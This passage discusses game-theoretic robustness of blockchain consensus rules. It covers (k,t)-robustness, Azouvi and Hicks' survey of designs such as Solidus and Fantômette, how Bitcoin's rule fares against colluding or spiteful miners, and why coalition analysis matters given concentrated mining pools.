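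Robustness is a stricter requirement. An equilibrium is (k, t)-robust if no coalition of up to k players gains by deviating and no group of up to t irrational players can harm the rest. Azouvi and Hicks report that earlier researchers proved no protocol can achieve this if any participant may crash and communication is necessary and costly. Azouvi and Hicks found only two blockchain designs, Solidus and Fantômette, whose designers considered robustness.

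Bitcoin's rule fails the first half of this requirement for the five miners once k reaches 2, because the two largest can take the whole chain. As for the second half, no single miner can raise its own share by deviating at γ = 0. The shares add up to 100%, so no single miner can lower the combined share of the other four either, even if it acts irrationally. But it could still target one of them. For example, the miner with 30% could try to orphan only the blocks of the miner with 12%. It would lose some of its own share, and the other three would gain.

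Nash equilibrium is the right concept for deciding whether a rule is weakly or strongly incentive compatible, because the definitions specify it. Testing whether a group of miners can gain by deviating together seems more informative for judging whether a real blockchain is safe, since a few pools control most of Bitcoin's mining power and their operators can easily contact one another.
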